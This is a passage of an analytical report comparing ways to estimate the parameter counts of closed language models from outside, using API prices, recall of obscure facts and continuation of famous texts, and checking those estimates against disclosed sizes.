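| GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | $2.50 | 11.5 trillion | 3.5 to 38 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | $3.00 | 16.5 trillion | 5.1 to 54 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 2026 | $5.00 | 46 trillion | 14 to 150 trillion |

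Premoli and colleagues call the GPT-5.2 Pro figure "likely inaccurate" and warn that the method is reliable only within the range of the data used to fit it. This warning should apply to most of the table. Few open-weight models had even one trillion parameters in April 2026, so all the estimates above ten trillion are extrapolations.

The size estimate also depends more on the choice of curve than on the model. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and the 2025 curve makes it six times as large as GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 costs more. The 2026 curve would give GPT-5.2 about 5.6 trillion parameters, one-thirteenth of the 2025 curve's estimate.

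Part of the problem is that the curve predicts price from size and is then inverted to estimate size. Inverting it attributes any price difference entirely to size, although other factors also affect prices. Because the curve is so flat, small differences in price become huge differences in estimated size. Fitting a curve that predicts size directly from price would allow for the other factors. If the fit reported for 2026 was calculated on logarithms, the exponent for size would be 0.58/0.5, or about 1.2, instead of 2. Doubling the price would then multiply the estimated size by 2.2 instead of 4.

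### Price changes without a change of model

A price change for an unchanged model directly tests whether price indicates size, because the size estimate should stay the same. On June 10, 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3 from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025). In its developer forum announcement, *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro*, OpenAI credited improvements to its serving software and wrote, "Same exact model—just cheaper" (edwinarbus, 2025). Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison that OpenAI had not changed the weights or quantised them (stored them in fewer bits), and that it would have given a changed model a new name.

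Competition may also have played a part. Neowin (2025) pointed out that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had offered nearly the same performance for a quarter of o3's old price. If the software improvements explain the whole cut, o3's serving cost fell by a factor of five with the same parameters. If they explain none of it and the new price covers costs, the old price was at least five times the cost. The regression's 2025 curve would give a size estimate for o3 about 135 times smaller at the new price than at the old one.

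DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a better test because its size is public and its price both fell and rose. It was released on April 24, 2026, four days after the date of the regression's data, so it can't have influenced the fit. Republic World's *China's DeepSeek Slashes AI Prices With 75% Discount on V4-Pro Model* describes a discount that was due to end on May 5. DeepSeek extended it and then made the lower price permanent, according to The Tech Portal's *China’s DeepSeek permanently cuts prices of flagship V4-Pro AI model by 75%* (2026). In August, DeepSeek (2026) replaced the preview with a production version and announced separate peak and off-peak rates, which its *Models & Pricing* page lists. The last column applies the 2026 curve to each input price.

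| Price in 2026 | Input | Output | Estimated total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch in April | $1.74 | $3.48 | 5.6 trillion |
| After the 75 percent cut | $0.435 | $0.87 | 0.35 trillion |
| Off-peak, from August 16 | $0.66 | $1.98 | 0.80 trillion |
| Peak, from August 16 | $1.32 | $3.96 | 3.2 trillion |

The true total is 1.6 trillion parameters, or 1.7 trillion for the August version. The estimate is 3.5 times too high at the launch price and 4.6 times too low after the price cut. Both errors are outside the regression's range for 2026, which extends a factor of 3.3 either way.

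Before the August increase, TechNode found DeepSeek's production version listed at the old rates of $0.435 and $0.87, so its peak input price tripled without a change of version. That version also includes a module for speculative decoding, which normally makes output cheaper to produce. DeepSeek now doubles its prices for two periods every weekday, when demand for its chips is presumably highest.

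Other hosts also vary the price of the same parameters. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists the August version at an input price of $1.32 for immediate answers, $0.99 for delayed ones and $0.66 for answers within 24 hours. The April version is still available through OpenRouter, where overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026) tracked its input price from $0.53 to $0.89, down to $0.59 and back to $0.89 between November 29 and December 4. OpenRouter passes requests to several hosts, so the listed price may have changed because a different host became the default.

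Reports offer two explanations for DeepSeek's spring price cut, and neither involves the model's size. The Tech Portal points to the growing supply of Huawei's AI chips, while Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model* (2026) suggests that DeepSeek wanted to undercut its competitors.

### What customers pay for besides size

Customers may pay considerably less per token than a model's list price because providers discount cached input. For R1, DeepSeek charged 14 cents per million cached input tokens instead of 55, so with 56 percent of the input cached, the average was 32 cents. The discount also varies between models and over time. After the spring cut, a cached token for V4-Pro cost 1/120 of the normal input price, and since August it has cost 1/30. Someone who infers size from a customer's total bill could therefore conclude that a model is small when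 the bill is low because the prompts were repetitive.

Long prompts can raise a model's price without any change in its size, because each token costs more to serve. In June 2025, Google charged $1.25 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro with prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $2.50 with longer ones. On the regression's 2025 curve, the higher price corresponds to a model eight times larger, although both prices are for the same model.

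Reasoning models generate output tokens that customers pay for but never see. A user who replied to OpenAI's o3 announcement found that OpenAI charged for 36 output tokens when o3-pro gave a 26-token answer, which raised the price per visible token by 38 percent. For o1-pro, OpenAI charged for 193 more tokens than the user received. Hard questions can involve far more hidden reasoning, so the cost of an answer is worse evidence of size than the price per billed token.

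The price per token isn't always comparable between models either. OpenAI charged ten times as much for o3-pro as for o3 and explained that o3-pro "uses even more compute". A provider can use more compute by running the same parameters for longer, which may be why the regression gave an absurd size for GPT-5.2 Pro.

Large customers may not pay list prices. *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2026) presents an economic model in which a seller does best with contracts that commit customers to a total budget. Customers then spend that budget on different classes of token, each priced at the cost of serving one more token. The seller's profit would come from the contract, which outsiders don't see.

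### When a price limits size

If a provider doesn't sell at a loss, its price is an upper bound on its serving cost. To turn this into a limit on size, we have to assume cheap hardware and high utilisation, since a less efficient provider could serve fewer parameters at the same price. On H100s at $2 an hour and half their peak rate, each billion active parameters adds about 0.11 cents to the cost of a million input tokens. o3's price of $2 per million input tokens therefore limits it to 1.8 trillion active parameters. Its old price of $10 would have allowed 9 trillion, but the weights didn't change, so the lower limit also applies to the earlier period. The best price to use is therefore the lowest regular price a provider has charged for the same parameters.

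These upper limits are loose. V4-Pro's price of $0.435 per million input tokens would allow 390 billion active parameters, eight times the true number. At $8, Claude Fable 5.2 could have as many as 7.2 trillion, or twice that on chips that do the same arithmetic for half the cost. An input price is weak evidence of total parameters, because a provider with large batches can add idle experts without adding much to the cost of processing a prompt. No price sets a lower limit on size, since a provider can charge a high margin on a small model.

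The upper bound fails if the provider sells the tokens at a loss. Scher warns that even the cheapest hosts of open models may accept losses to gain customers, and Google offers some models free. Temporary promotional prices are weak evidence for the same reason. A provider could also sell input below cost and recover the money on output, so a careful analyst would compare the total price of a typical request with its total cost.

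The bound is most reliable when several independent hosts have charged similar low prices for months, because they are unlikely to all be subsidising customers for that long. That kind of competition exists only for open-weight models, whose sizes are already public. For a closed model, the nearest substitute would be a stable price from a developer whose accounts show that API revenue exceeds the cost of serving API customers. The published figures from Anthropic's filing combine serving costs with training costs, so they don't establish this for Claude.

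## Memorised facts as evidence of total parameters

Unlike price and speed, the facts a model has memorised depend on its parameters and not on how the provider serves it. Two methods from spring 2026 estimate size from what a model has memorised. Li asks models about obscure facts, and Nikolić asks them to continue famous texts. Both methods need only an API that returns text.

### Why a fact takes up parameters

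A model can work out the product of two numbers that never appeared together in its training data, but it can't work out that Eliot, Maine, was founded in 1810, so its parameters have to store that year. Li calls such facts incompressible, because better reasoning can't replace the stored information. A founding year is still partly predictable, since it almost certainly lies between 1500 and 2025. That leaves about 500 possibilities, and specifying one of them takes about 9 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.

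If a network can store at most *c* bits per parameter, then storing *F* facts of *b* bits each requires

$$
N \ge \frac{Fb}{c}
$$

parameters. Experiments put *c* at about 2 to 3.6. Li takes the lower figure from Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who used invented facts, and the higher one from Morris and colleagues, who measured memorisation differently. Benjamin and Lawrence, in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), a critique of Li's work on the forum LessWrong, add that the study with invented facts found only 1.4 bits for mixture-of-experts models. At 2 bits, a billion parameters could hold about 220 million founding years.

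The inequality alone is useless for estimating the size of a commercial model. Li's test has 1,400 questions, and at 9 bits each, all the answers would fit in 6,300 parameters. The questions are informative only as a sample of the far larger number of facts a model has stored, which nobody can count. Li therefore gives the same questions to open-weight models of known size and uses their scores to convert a commercial model's score into a parameter count. The result is a statistical estimate, not a proven lower bound. The capacity argument explains why the estimate is often too low, since a large model that was trained on too little data, or that declines to answer, will look smaller than it is.

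### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li released the first version of the test, Incompressible Knowledge Probes, in April 2026 and later revised it. The questions fall into seven tiers of 200. Li set the tiers with six landmark models of increasing size, placing each question in the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly:

| Tier | Landmark model | Parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
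| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
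| 7 | none | | country of the mountain Tadekho Hill |

GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions, but about 82 percent of its candidates fell into the first two tiers whatever difficulty Li asked for. Li drew harder questions from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and from the publication records of computer scientists. The questions about scientists ask for a person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Naming the right field without one of these details earns half a mark.

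In the revised version, a correct answer earns one mark, while a wrong answer and a refusal both earn nothing. A model's score *A* is the average of its seven tier scores. Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, with sizes from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

$$
A = 0.159\,\log_{10} N + 0.242
$$

Here *N* is the total number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points to the score, and size explains 91 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910).

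The line is straight partly by design. Within one tier, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, starting low for small models, rising steeply, then levelling off. Li spaced the landmarks so that each tier's steep part comes at a different model size, and the average of seven staggered curves is close to a line. This is a sensible way to build a measuring scale, but the high R² is therefore not evidence of a natural law relating knowledge to size.

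Li tested the estimates by leaving out each model in turn, refitting the line to the other 92 and estimating the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimate was within a factor of 2 of the true size for 72 percent of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86 percent. The 90 percent prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Two of the worst misses were Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, estimated at about 490 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion but was estimated at 18 billion.

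Even these figures are probably too favourable for closed models, because Li excluded some open models that refused too often or whose later training had damaged their recall. An outsider can also see when a closed model refuses, but can't easily tell how much the refusals distort the estimate without knowing the model's true size.

The scale seems stable over time, unlike benchmark matching of the kind Gao tried in 2021. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month, but on Li's questions they gained only 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated this analysis on the first version's data, allowing for differences between developers and model families, and reached the same conclusion. Smaller models have become much better at reasoning, but they don't recall obscure facts any better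 than older models of the same size.

### From a score to a size

To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solves the fitted equation for *N*:

$$
N = 10^{(A - 0.242)/0.159}
$$

GPT-5.4 scored 72.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent. Their estimated sizes, in billions of parameters, are

$$
10^{(0.723 - 0.242)/0.159} \approx 1{,}060 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10^{(0.826 - 0.242)/0.159} \approx 4{,}710
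$$

A 10.3-point difference in score translates to a 4.4-fold difference in estimated size. Each percentage point changes the estimate by 16 percent, wherever the model is on the line. The prediction interval's factor of 3.2 corresponds to only 8 points.

Small choices in testing can therefore change the size estimate substantially. Li compared 30 pairs in which the same model ran with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the score by 2.3 points on average, enough to add 40 percent to the estimated size. The effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose estimated size grew about twelvefold.

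### Why recall follows total parameters

A test with hundreds of questions draws on many of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, so the score should follow total rather than active parameters.

Li's data support this. Among 41 open mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in scores and active parameters explained 41 percent. For DeepSeek-V3, the line for dense models predicts a score of about 48 percent from its 37 billion active parameters and about 67 percent from its 671 billion total parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence found that mixture-of-experts models with about 600 billion total parameters behave like dense models of that size.

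They also warn that the two percentages exaggerate the difference. Most models in the sample have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, so active counts vary too little to explain much. In the first version of the paper, the median fold error was 1.69 for a fit on active parameters and 1.49 for a fit on total parameters, a modest gap.

Mixture-of-experts models also scored 2 to 4 points higher than dense models with the same total parameter count. Mixture-of-experts models should have scored lower if they store only 1.4 bits per parameter and dense models store 2, so storage limits alone don't explain the scores.

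### Estimates for closed models

Li's revised paper gives these 90 percent bands for some of the best-known closed models:

| Model | Score | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 83.4% | 1.7 to 17.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 0.94 to 9.6 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 0.68 to 6.9 trillion |
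| o3 | 76.9% | 0.65 to 6.7 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 76.6% | 0.62 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (reasoning on) | 75.1% | 0.50 to 5.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.33 to 3.4 trillion |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 71.0% | 0.28 to 2.8 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 68.8% | 0.20 to 2.0 trillion |

The bands for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 overlap between 1.5 and 3.4 trillion, so the scores suggest that GPT-5.5 is larger but don't establish it.

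Above a trillion parameters, the real uncertainty is greater than the bands show. Only two calibration points lie in that region, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion and the Kimi K2 series at about 1 trillion. GPT-5.5's central estimate of 4.7 trillion is about three times the size of the largest calibration model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose score also depends more than any other model's on whether reasoning is on. Fitting the line to mixture-of-experts models alone, which might be the better comparison, would raise the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 5.5 trillion.

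Li leaves out the Gemini 3 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the landmark for tier six, so it answers 94 percent of that tier's questions almost by definition.

Estimating size from recall avoids at least one of the errors that come from estimating it from price. The price regression by Premoli and colleagues gave an absurdly large size for GPT-5.2 Pro, but the model scored only 0.8 points higher than ordinary GPT-5.2 on Li's questions. GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro also scored within about a point of their cheaper counterparts. This fits the explanation that Pro customers pay for more computation per answer rather than for a larger model, although GPT-5.4 Pro is an exception, with a lead of 5.5 points.

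### The dispute over the first version

The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread widely on Twitter. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the published code and found two problems.

One discrepancy was in the scoring. That version deducted a mark for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could score below zero on a hard tier. According to the paper, such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess more and are wrong more often. Removing the floor at zero lowered the average score from about 0.05 to −0.39 for models below a billion parameters, but only from 0.57 to 0.51 for models above 500 billion.

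The floor flattened the line by raising its low end. A tenfold increase in size added about 15 points with the floor, compared with 28 points without it. Ten extra points for a closed model would therefore multiply its estimated size by 4.8 with the floor, but only by 2.3 without it. The floor inflated the estimated sizes of the largest models even though it changed their scores very little.

The other problem was faulty questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 as ambiguous, 86 about researchers and 45 from Wikidata. For the question of which country Cape Simpson is in, the expected answer is "Greenland", but Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. For Dan Suciu's field, the expected answer is programming languages, although his most-cited work is on databases, so a model that answered "databases" lost a mark.

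They then removed both the floor and the ambiguous questions. The table compares their results with both versions of Li's paper, in trillions of parameters, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

| Model | Li, first version | Benjamin and Lawrence | Li, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 (0.26 to 8.3) | 4.7 (1.5 to 15.1) |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 1.3 (0.23 to 7.6) | 2.0 (0.61 to 6.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 | 1.1 (0.20 to 6.5) | 0.74 (0.23 to 2.4) |
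| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.66 (0.12 to 3.8) | 0.77 (0.24 to 2.5) |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.54 | 0.77 (0.14 to 4.4) | 0.69 (0.22 to 2.2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 | 4.7 (0.82 to 26.5) | excluded |

The recalculated figures follow the scoring that Li described, but they aren't necessarily closer to the truth, because that scoring predicts the sizes of open models less well. Removing the floor lowered R² from 0.917 to 0.815 and widened the interval from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7 either way. A commenter on the critique objected to the change for this reason. Benjamin and Lawrence don't defend 1.5 trillion as GPT-5.5's size. They accept that recall rises with the logarithm of size and that the basic idea is sound, but they take the sixfold drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices.

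Li largely agreed. In a comment on *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, he wrote that he and his coding agents had produced the paper, code, data and website in about four days, without outside review. His estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters across ten combinations of penalty, floor and calibration set. He concluded that the method currently "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

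In the revision, Li dropped the penalty for wrong answers, so scores can no longer be negative and a floor has no effect. He also removed 89 faulty questions, which raised R² from 0.900 to 0.910 and changed individual estimates for frontier models by less than 5 percent.

These two changes don't account for most of GPT-5.5's fall to 4.7 trillion. Scoring without a penalty had already given 7.6 trillion on the original data, and the original scoring gives 4.9 trillion on the revised data, down from 8.8 trillion. The rest of the fall may come from the different set of calibration models.

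A small penalty would also have fitted the open models better. Deducting a quarter of a mark raises R² to between 0.931 and 0.936, and puts GPT-5.5 at 3.0 trillion parameters without a floor or 4.1 trillion with one. Li chose no penalty because it leaves nothing to adjust. That is a reasonable response to the dispute, but it means the test counts every refusal as ignorance.

### Why Claude Opus seems to shrink

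With reasoning off, Li's line puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the fall in the estimates to the later versions declining to answer far more often. Deducting a mark for each wrong answer, which favours models that decline over those that guess, raises the estimate for Opus 4.7 to 1.2 trillion.

The effect can be strong, as an earlier pair of Claude models shows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15 percent of the tier-five questions, while its successor, Sonnet 4, declined 85 percent. Sonnet 4's overall score was 21.5 points lower, which on Li's line would mean a fall from 1.1 trillion parameters to 49 billion. Li's wording may encourage models to decline, because the questions about researchers include an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person.

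When a model declines to answer, outsiders can't tell whether it has stored the answer. Li tries to identify related models by comparing their wrong answers, since models with the same parameters often give the same false answer to an obscure question. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 gave no matching answers on the 15 questions that both got wrong, so they may be separately trained networks and could really differ in size. Refusals are still the more likely explanation for most of the fall.

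The revised scoring favours models that guess, because wrong answers lose no marks and some guesses are right. When GPT-4.1 missed a question in the hardest three tiers, it gave a wrong answer 98 to 99 percent of the time instead of declining. Deducting one mark for each wrong answer lowers its estimate from 2.2 to 1.2 trillion parameters. Part of the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the table therefore comes from how readily they answer.

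### Continuing famous texts

Nikolić has models predict the next word of texts such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and *Alice in Wonderland* instead of asking them questions. Almost every large training set contains these texts, often many times. If all models have seen them about equally often, differences in how well the models remember the texts should mostly reflect size.

Nikolić took 100 random passages of each of six lengths (4, 8, 10, 12, 16 and 24 tokens) from each of 37 popular texts, and asked each model for the next word using five differently worded prompts. A passage counted as correct if any of the five answers was right. He did the same with four recent, obscure texts to measure how well a model predicts words it can't have memorised, and subtracted this baseline from each result. Keeping the results both with and without the subtraction gives 2 × 6 × 37 = 444 numbers per model, which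 he calls its accuracy profile. Building each profile takes 123,000 prompts.

The scaling-law estimator reduces each profile to one number, *z*, using principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of the 444 results that varies most between models. Nikolić assumes that models differ in these results mainly because they differ in size, so that *z* measures size. Fitting a curve to 19 dense open-weight models with between 8 and 405 billion parameters gave

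$$
\hat{N} = 41.18\,e^{0.62z}
$$

in billions of parameters, so an increase of 1 in *z* multiplies the estimated size by about 1.9. The fit has an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, all 19 estimates were within a factor of 2 of the true size. That is better than Li's result, but the test covers far fewer models and no mixture-of-experts designs.

The pairwise test estimates only which of two models is larger. It averages the difference in accuracy over the six lengths, giving one number per text, and then checks whether one model's lead could be due to chance. If neither model had a real advantage, each would be equally likely to lead on any given text. Suppose there were only five texts and the first model led on all of them. Only one of the 32 ways to assign the leads gives the first model a total that high, so the probability of this result by chance is 1/32, or about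 3 percent. Treating each text as one unit matters because a model trained on unusually many copies of *Hamlet* will do well on it at every length. Across the 342 ordered pairs of dense models, about 91 percent of the test's positive results were correct, and it detected 87 percent of the pairs in which the first model was larger.

For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić claims only a lower bound on total parameters. The bound is either half the scaling-law estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the target significantly outperforms, whichever is higher. It was below the true total for all 16 open models he tried, often far below. It was 405 billion for Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, and 111 billion for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which Nikolić also lists at a trillion.

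These bounds held in all sixteen cases, but that record is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 17 percent. Nikolić also argues that a mixture-of-experts model can't perform better than a dense model with the same total parameters, so the estimate shouldn't exceed the true size even before halving. But the estimate for WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion parameters, was 302 billion, and the bound held only because the estimate was halved.

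### Where the two methods disagree

Nikolić tested 21 closed models. The table shows some of his results beside Li's bands, in billions of parameters. Li's figures for the two 4.6 models come from runs with reasoning on, and the band for Sonnet 4 comes from applying Li's line to its score.

| Model | Nikolić's lower bound | Nikolić's estimate before halving | Li's 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 866 | 503 to 5,100 |
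| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 | 563 | 240 to 2,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 405 | 572 | 15 to 157 |
| GPT-5.3 | 217 | 435 | 330 to 3,400 |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 163 | 334 to 3,400 |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 | 122 | 677 to 6,900 |

Nikolić's lower bound for Sonnet 4 is above the top of Li's band, so at least one of them is wrong. Li's figure is more doubtful because a model that refuses to name an obscure researcher may still continue *Hamlet*.

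The methods also rank models differently. Li's central estimates make GPT-4.1 nearly three times as large as Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Nikolić's make it less than a quarter as large. GPT-4.1's guessing explains some of this disagreement, but even Li's estimate with a full penalty, 1.2 trillion, is ten times Nikolić's. Nikolić interprets the differences between developers as different scaling strategies, with some keeping their models under a strict size limit. His results for open models don't justify that interpretation, because he also found a bound of 111 billion for MiMo-V2-Pro. The low figures for OpenAI's models could as easily reflect training that makes them worse at reciting books.

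The pairwise test also has an upper limit, because it can't produce a bound above the 405 billion parameters of the largest dense models in the calibration set. Nikolić suggests that this is why the test places the Sonnet models so close to Opus.

### Training data, distillation and retrieval

Li's method depends more on what each developer put into the training data. He found that general fame predicts recall poorly, and that models mostly recall facts that many documents state explicitly. A developer could therefore raise a model's score without adding parameters, by collecting more academic pages or repeating rare documents more often. Nikolić reduces this problem by choosing texts that every developer trains on. But a small model could easily memorise all 37 texts if its training repeated them often enough, so his method relies on the texts having roughly the same weight in each developer's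 training data.

A reader of the critique asked whether distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, could make small models look too large. The reply was that a distilled model has no more room for facts than any other model of its size, so it should look like a small model with very long training. That is plausible, but nobody in the discussion had tested it. Another reader expected Li's scale to increasingly underestimate the size of large new models, because developers may stop spending money on teaching models obscure facts and rely more on synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Nikolić's texts are less likely to disappear from training sets, although heavy specialisation, for instance in programming, can make a model forget them.

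Both methods assume that the answer comes from the model's parameters. If a provider let the model search the web, the estimate could be too high and would no longer be a lower bound. Li argues that this isn't happening, because no model answered more than about 28 percent of the tier-seven questions. Unlike Li, Nikolić also requires reasoning to be off, since working through a passage first could improve the answer. This rules out OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro models, and would rule out the GPT-6 models whose reasoning customers can't switch off.

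### How a provider could defeat the tests

A provider could make a model look smaller on Li's test by training it to decline obscure questions, as Anthropic seems to have done for other reasons. Training the model to forget famous texts or block word-for-word continuations, perhaps to avoid copyright disputes, could have the same effect on Nikolić's test. Nikolić assumes that providers don't do this deliberately and doesn't claim that the test would withstand it if they did.

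A developer could also easily make a model look larger. Li published his questions, although the same paper argues that they should stay private, so a developer could add the answers to the training data. Li's defence is that the procedure can generate a new set from other people and places within a few hours. A developer could also raise a model's score on Nikolić's test by training it for longer on classic literature. Switching to other books would be a weaker defence than Li's new questions, because only a limited number of texts are famous enough for the method.

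An auditor should give a low estimate little weight if the provider has a reason to hide the model's size. A high estimate is harder to explain away if the questions are new and the model cannot use a search engine.

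## How outside estimates compare with leaks and disclosures

Li estimates from a test of obscure facts that xAI's Grok 4.20 has about 689 billion parameters. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, says it has 500 billion. Such comparisons are the most direct check on outside estimates of closed models, but there are few of them. Many of the "true" sizes in circulation are rumours or other people's estimates, so judging an estimate fairly requires first checking the evidence for the true size.

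### Grading the evidence for a true size

| Grade | Evidence | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Published weights | totals can include or omit some parts | DeepSeek-V3 |
| B | The developer's own statement | outsiders can't check it | Musk on Grok |
| C | Leaked files or documents | they may not belong to the named model | Mistral's "miqu" |
| D | An unnamed source | nobody can judge the source's access | 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 |
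| E | A rival's claim | the rival may be guessing, and has a motive | Musk on Claude |

Published weights are the best evidence because anyone can count them, but the total depends on what the count includes. For example, counting DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's Engram memory raises its total by more than a third.

A developer knows the size of its own model, but it often publishes a round number and may not specify whether that means total or active parameters. Partial confirmations also get a B grade. For example, OpenAI confirmed the hidden dimensions of ada and babbage but not their parameter counts.

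Leaked files can be as good as published ones if someone shows where they came from. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model with 70 billion parameters under the name "miqu". Mistral's chief executive then confirmed that it was an old Mistral model that a customer's employee had leaked. This established the model's size, but only estimates made before the leak could be fairly tested against it.

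The scores below use only grades A to C, because grades D and E can show that two figures conflict but not which is right.

### Fold error and coverage

For an estimate *N̂* and a true size *N*, the fold error is

$$
F = \max\left(\frac{\hat{N}}{N},\ \frac{N}{\hat{N}}\right)
$$

A perfect estimate has a fold error of 1, and an estimate of half or twice the true size has a fold error of 2. The fold error for Grok 4.20 is 689/500, or about 1.4. Musk's figure of 500 billion has only one significant digit, so the true size could be from 450 to 550 billion, which would put the fold error between 1.25 and 1.53.

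Coverage is the share of a method's intervals that contain the true size. For well-calibrated 90 percent intervals, it should be about 90 percent. Li's interval for Grok 4.20, 215 billion to 2.2 trillion parameters, contains Musk's figure, but this is only a modest success because the upper bound is about ten times the lower bound.

The score also depends on which version of the model the analyst reports. Li tested Grok 4.20 with and without reasoning and listed the run without, which scored higher. The run with reasoning scored 66.5 percent, which corresponds to about 457 billion parameters on his line, a fold error of 1.1. The choice mattered much more in the first version of his paper, where the estimate was 542 billion with reasoning and 110 billion without. Benjamin and Lawrence's corrected estimate was 768 billion, a fold error of 1.5. Of all the published estimates, the uncorrected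 542 billion was closest to Musk's figure, but with a single model, that is more likely to be luck than a reason to prefer the old scoring.

### Two estimates that came before the disclosure

In 2021, OpenAI was selling access to four GPT-3 models called ada, babbage, curie and davinci without disclosing their sizes. Leo Gao of EleutherAI, an open language model research group, ran all four on public benchmarks and compared their scores with those in the GPT-3 paper, which lists model sizes. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, ada scored 43.4 percent. In the paper, the models with 350 million and 760 million parameters scored 43.6 and 51.0 percent. Babbage scored 54.5 percent, against 54.7 percent for the paper's 1.3 billion parameter model. Gao matched ada, babbage, curie and davinci to 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters,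 and described the evidence as suggestive but not ironclad.

Three years later, Carlini and colleagues recovered the widths of ada and babbage. Each width fits only the GPT-3 model that Gao had picked, which supports the first two matches. Nobody has published a recovered width for curie or davinci, and curie was the less certain match of the two. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell between those of the models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, but its accuracy on HellaSwag fell between those of the models with 6.7 and 13 billion.

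Gao had an easier task than anyone sizing a closed model today. He only had to choose among eight published sizes, all from the same developer and series. Neighbouring sizes mostly differed by a factor of about two, so the test couldn't have revealed a smaller error. If he had been sizing a new model from another developer, better training would have looked like extra parameters.

Thompson (2026), an independent analyst whose database covers more than 800 models, estimates parameter counts from evidence including prices, benchmark scores, the developer's supply of chips and comparisons with open models. By July 2025 he had put both Grok-3 and Grok-4 at about 3 trillion parameters. According to Thompson, Musk said on November 15, 2025, that both "are based on a 3 trillion parameter model" and that Grok-5 has 6 trillion.

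Thompson counts this as two matches, but it is only one if Grok-3 and Grok-4 share a base model. He had given both the same size because xAI had described Grok-4 as an upgrade through further training, not a new base model. The match is still impressive because he published the figure months before Musk's statement.

Thompson lists only public evidence for the Grok figures, but he also receives confidential information from several laboratories and writes that it directly shapes some of his entries, so readers can't tell whether he inferred a figure or was told it. He also chose the Grok case himself as the clearest test of his method, and his account of the method lists no misses. Two correct entries selected this way are weak evidence for the accuracy of a database with hundreds.

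### The scores

| Model | Estimate | Who and how | Date | Reported size | Grade | Fold error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 350 million | Gao, benchmark scores | 2021 | 350 million | B | 1.0 |
| babbage | 1.3 billion | Gao, benchmark scores | 2021 | 1.3 billion | B | 1.0 |
| Grok-3 | 3 trillion | Thompson, mixed evidence | 2025 | 3 trillion | B | 1.0 |
| Grok-4 | 3 trillion | Thompson, mixed evidence | 2025 | 3 trillion | B | 1.0 |
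| Grok-3 | 2.1 trillion | Li, obscure facts | 2026 | 3 trillion | B | 1.4 |
| Grok-4 | 2.0 trillion | Li, obscure facts | 2026 | 3 trillion | B | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 689 billion | Li, obscure facts | 2026 | 0.5 trillion | B | 1.4 |
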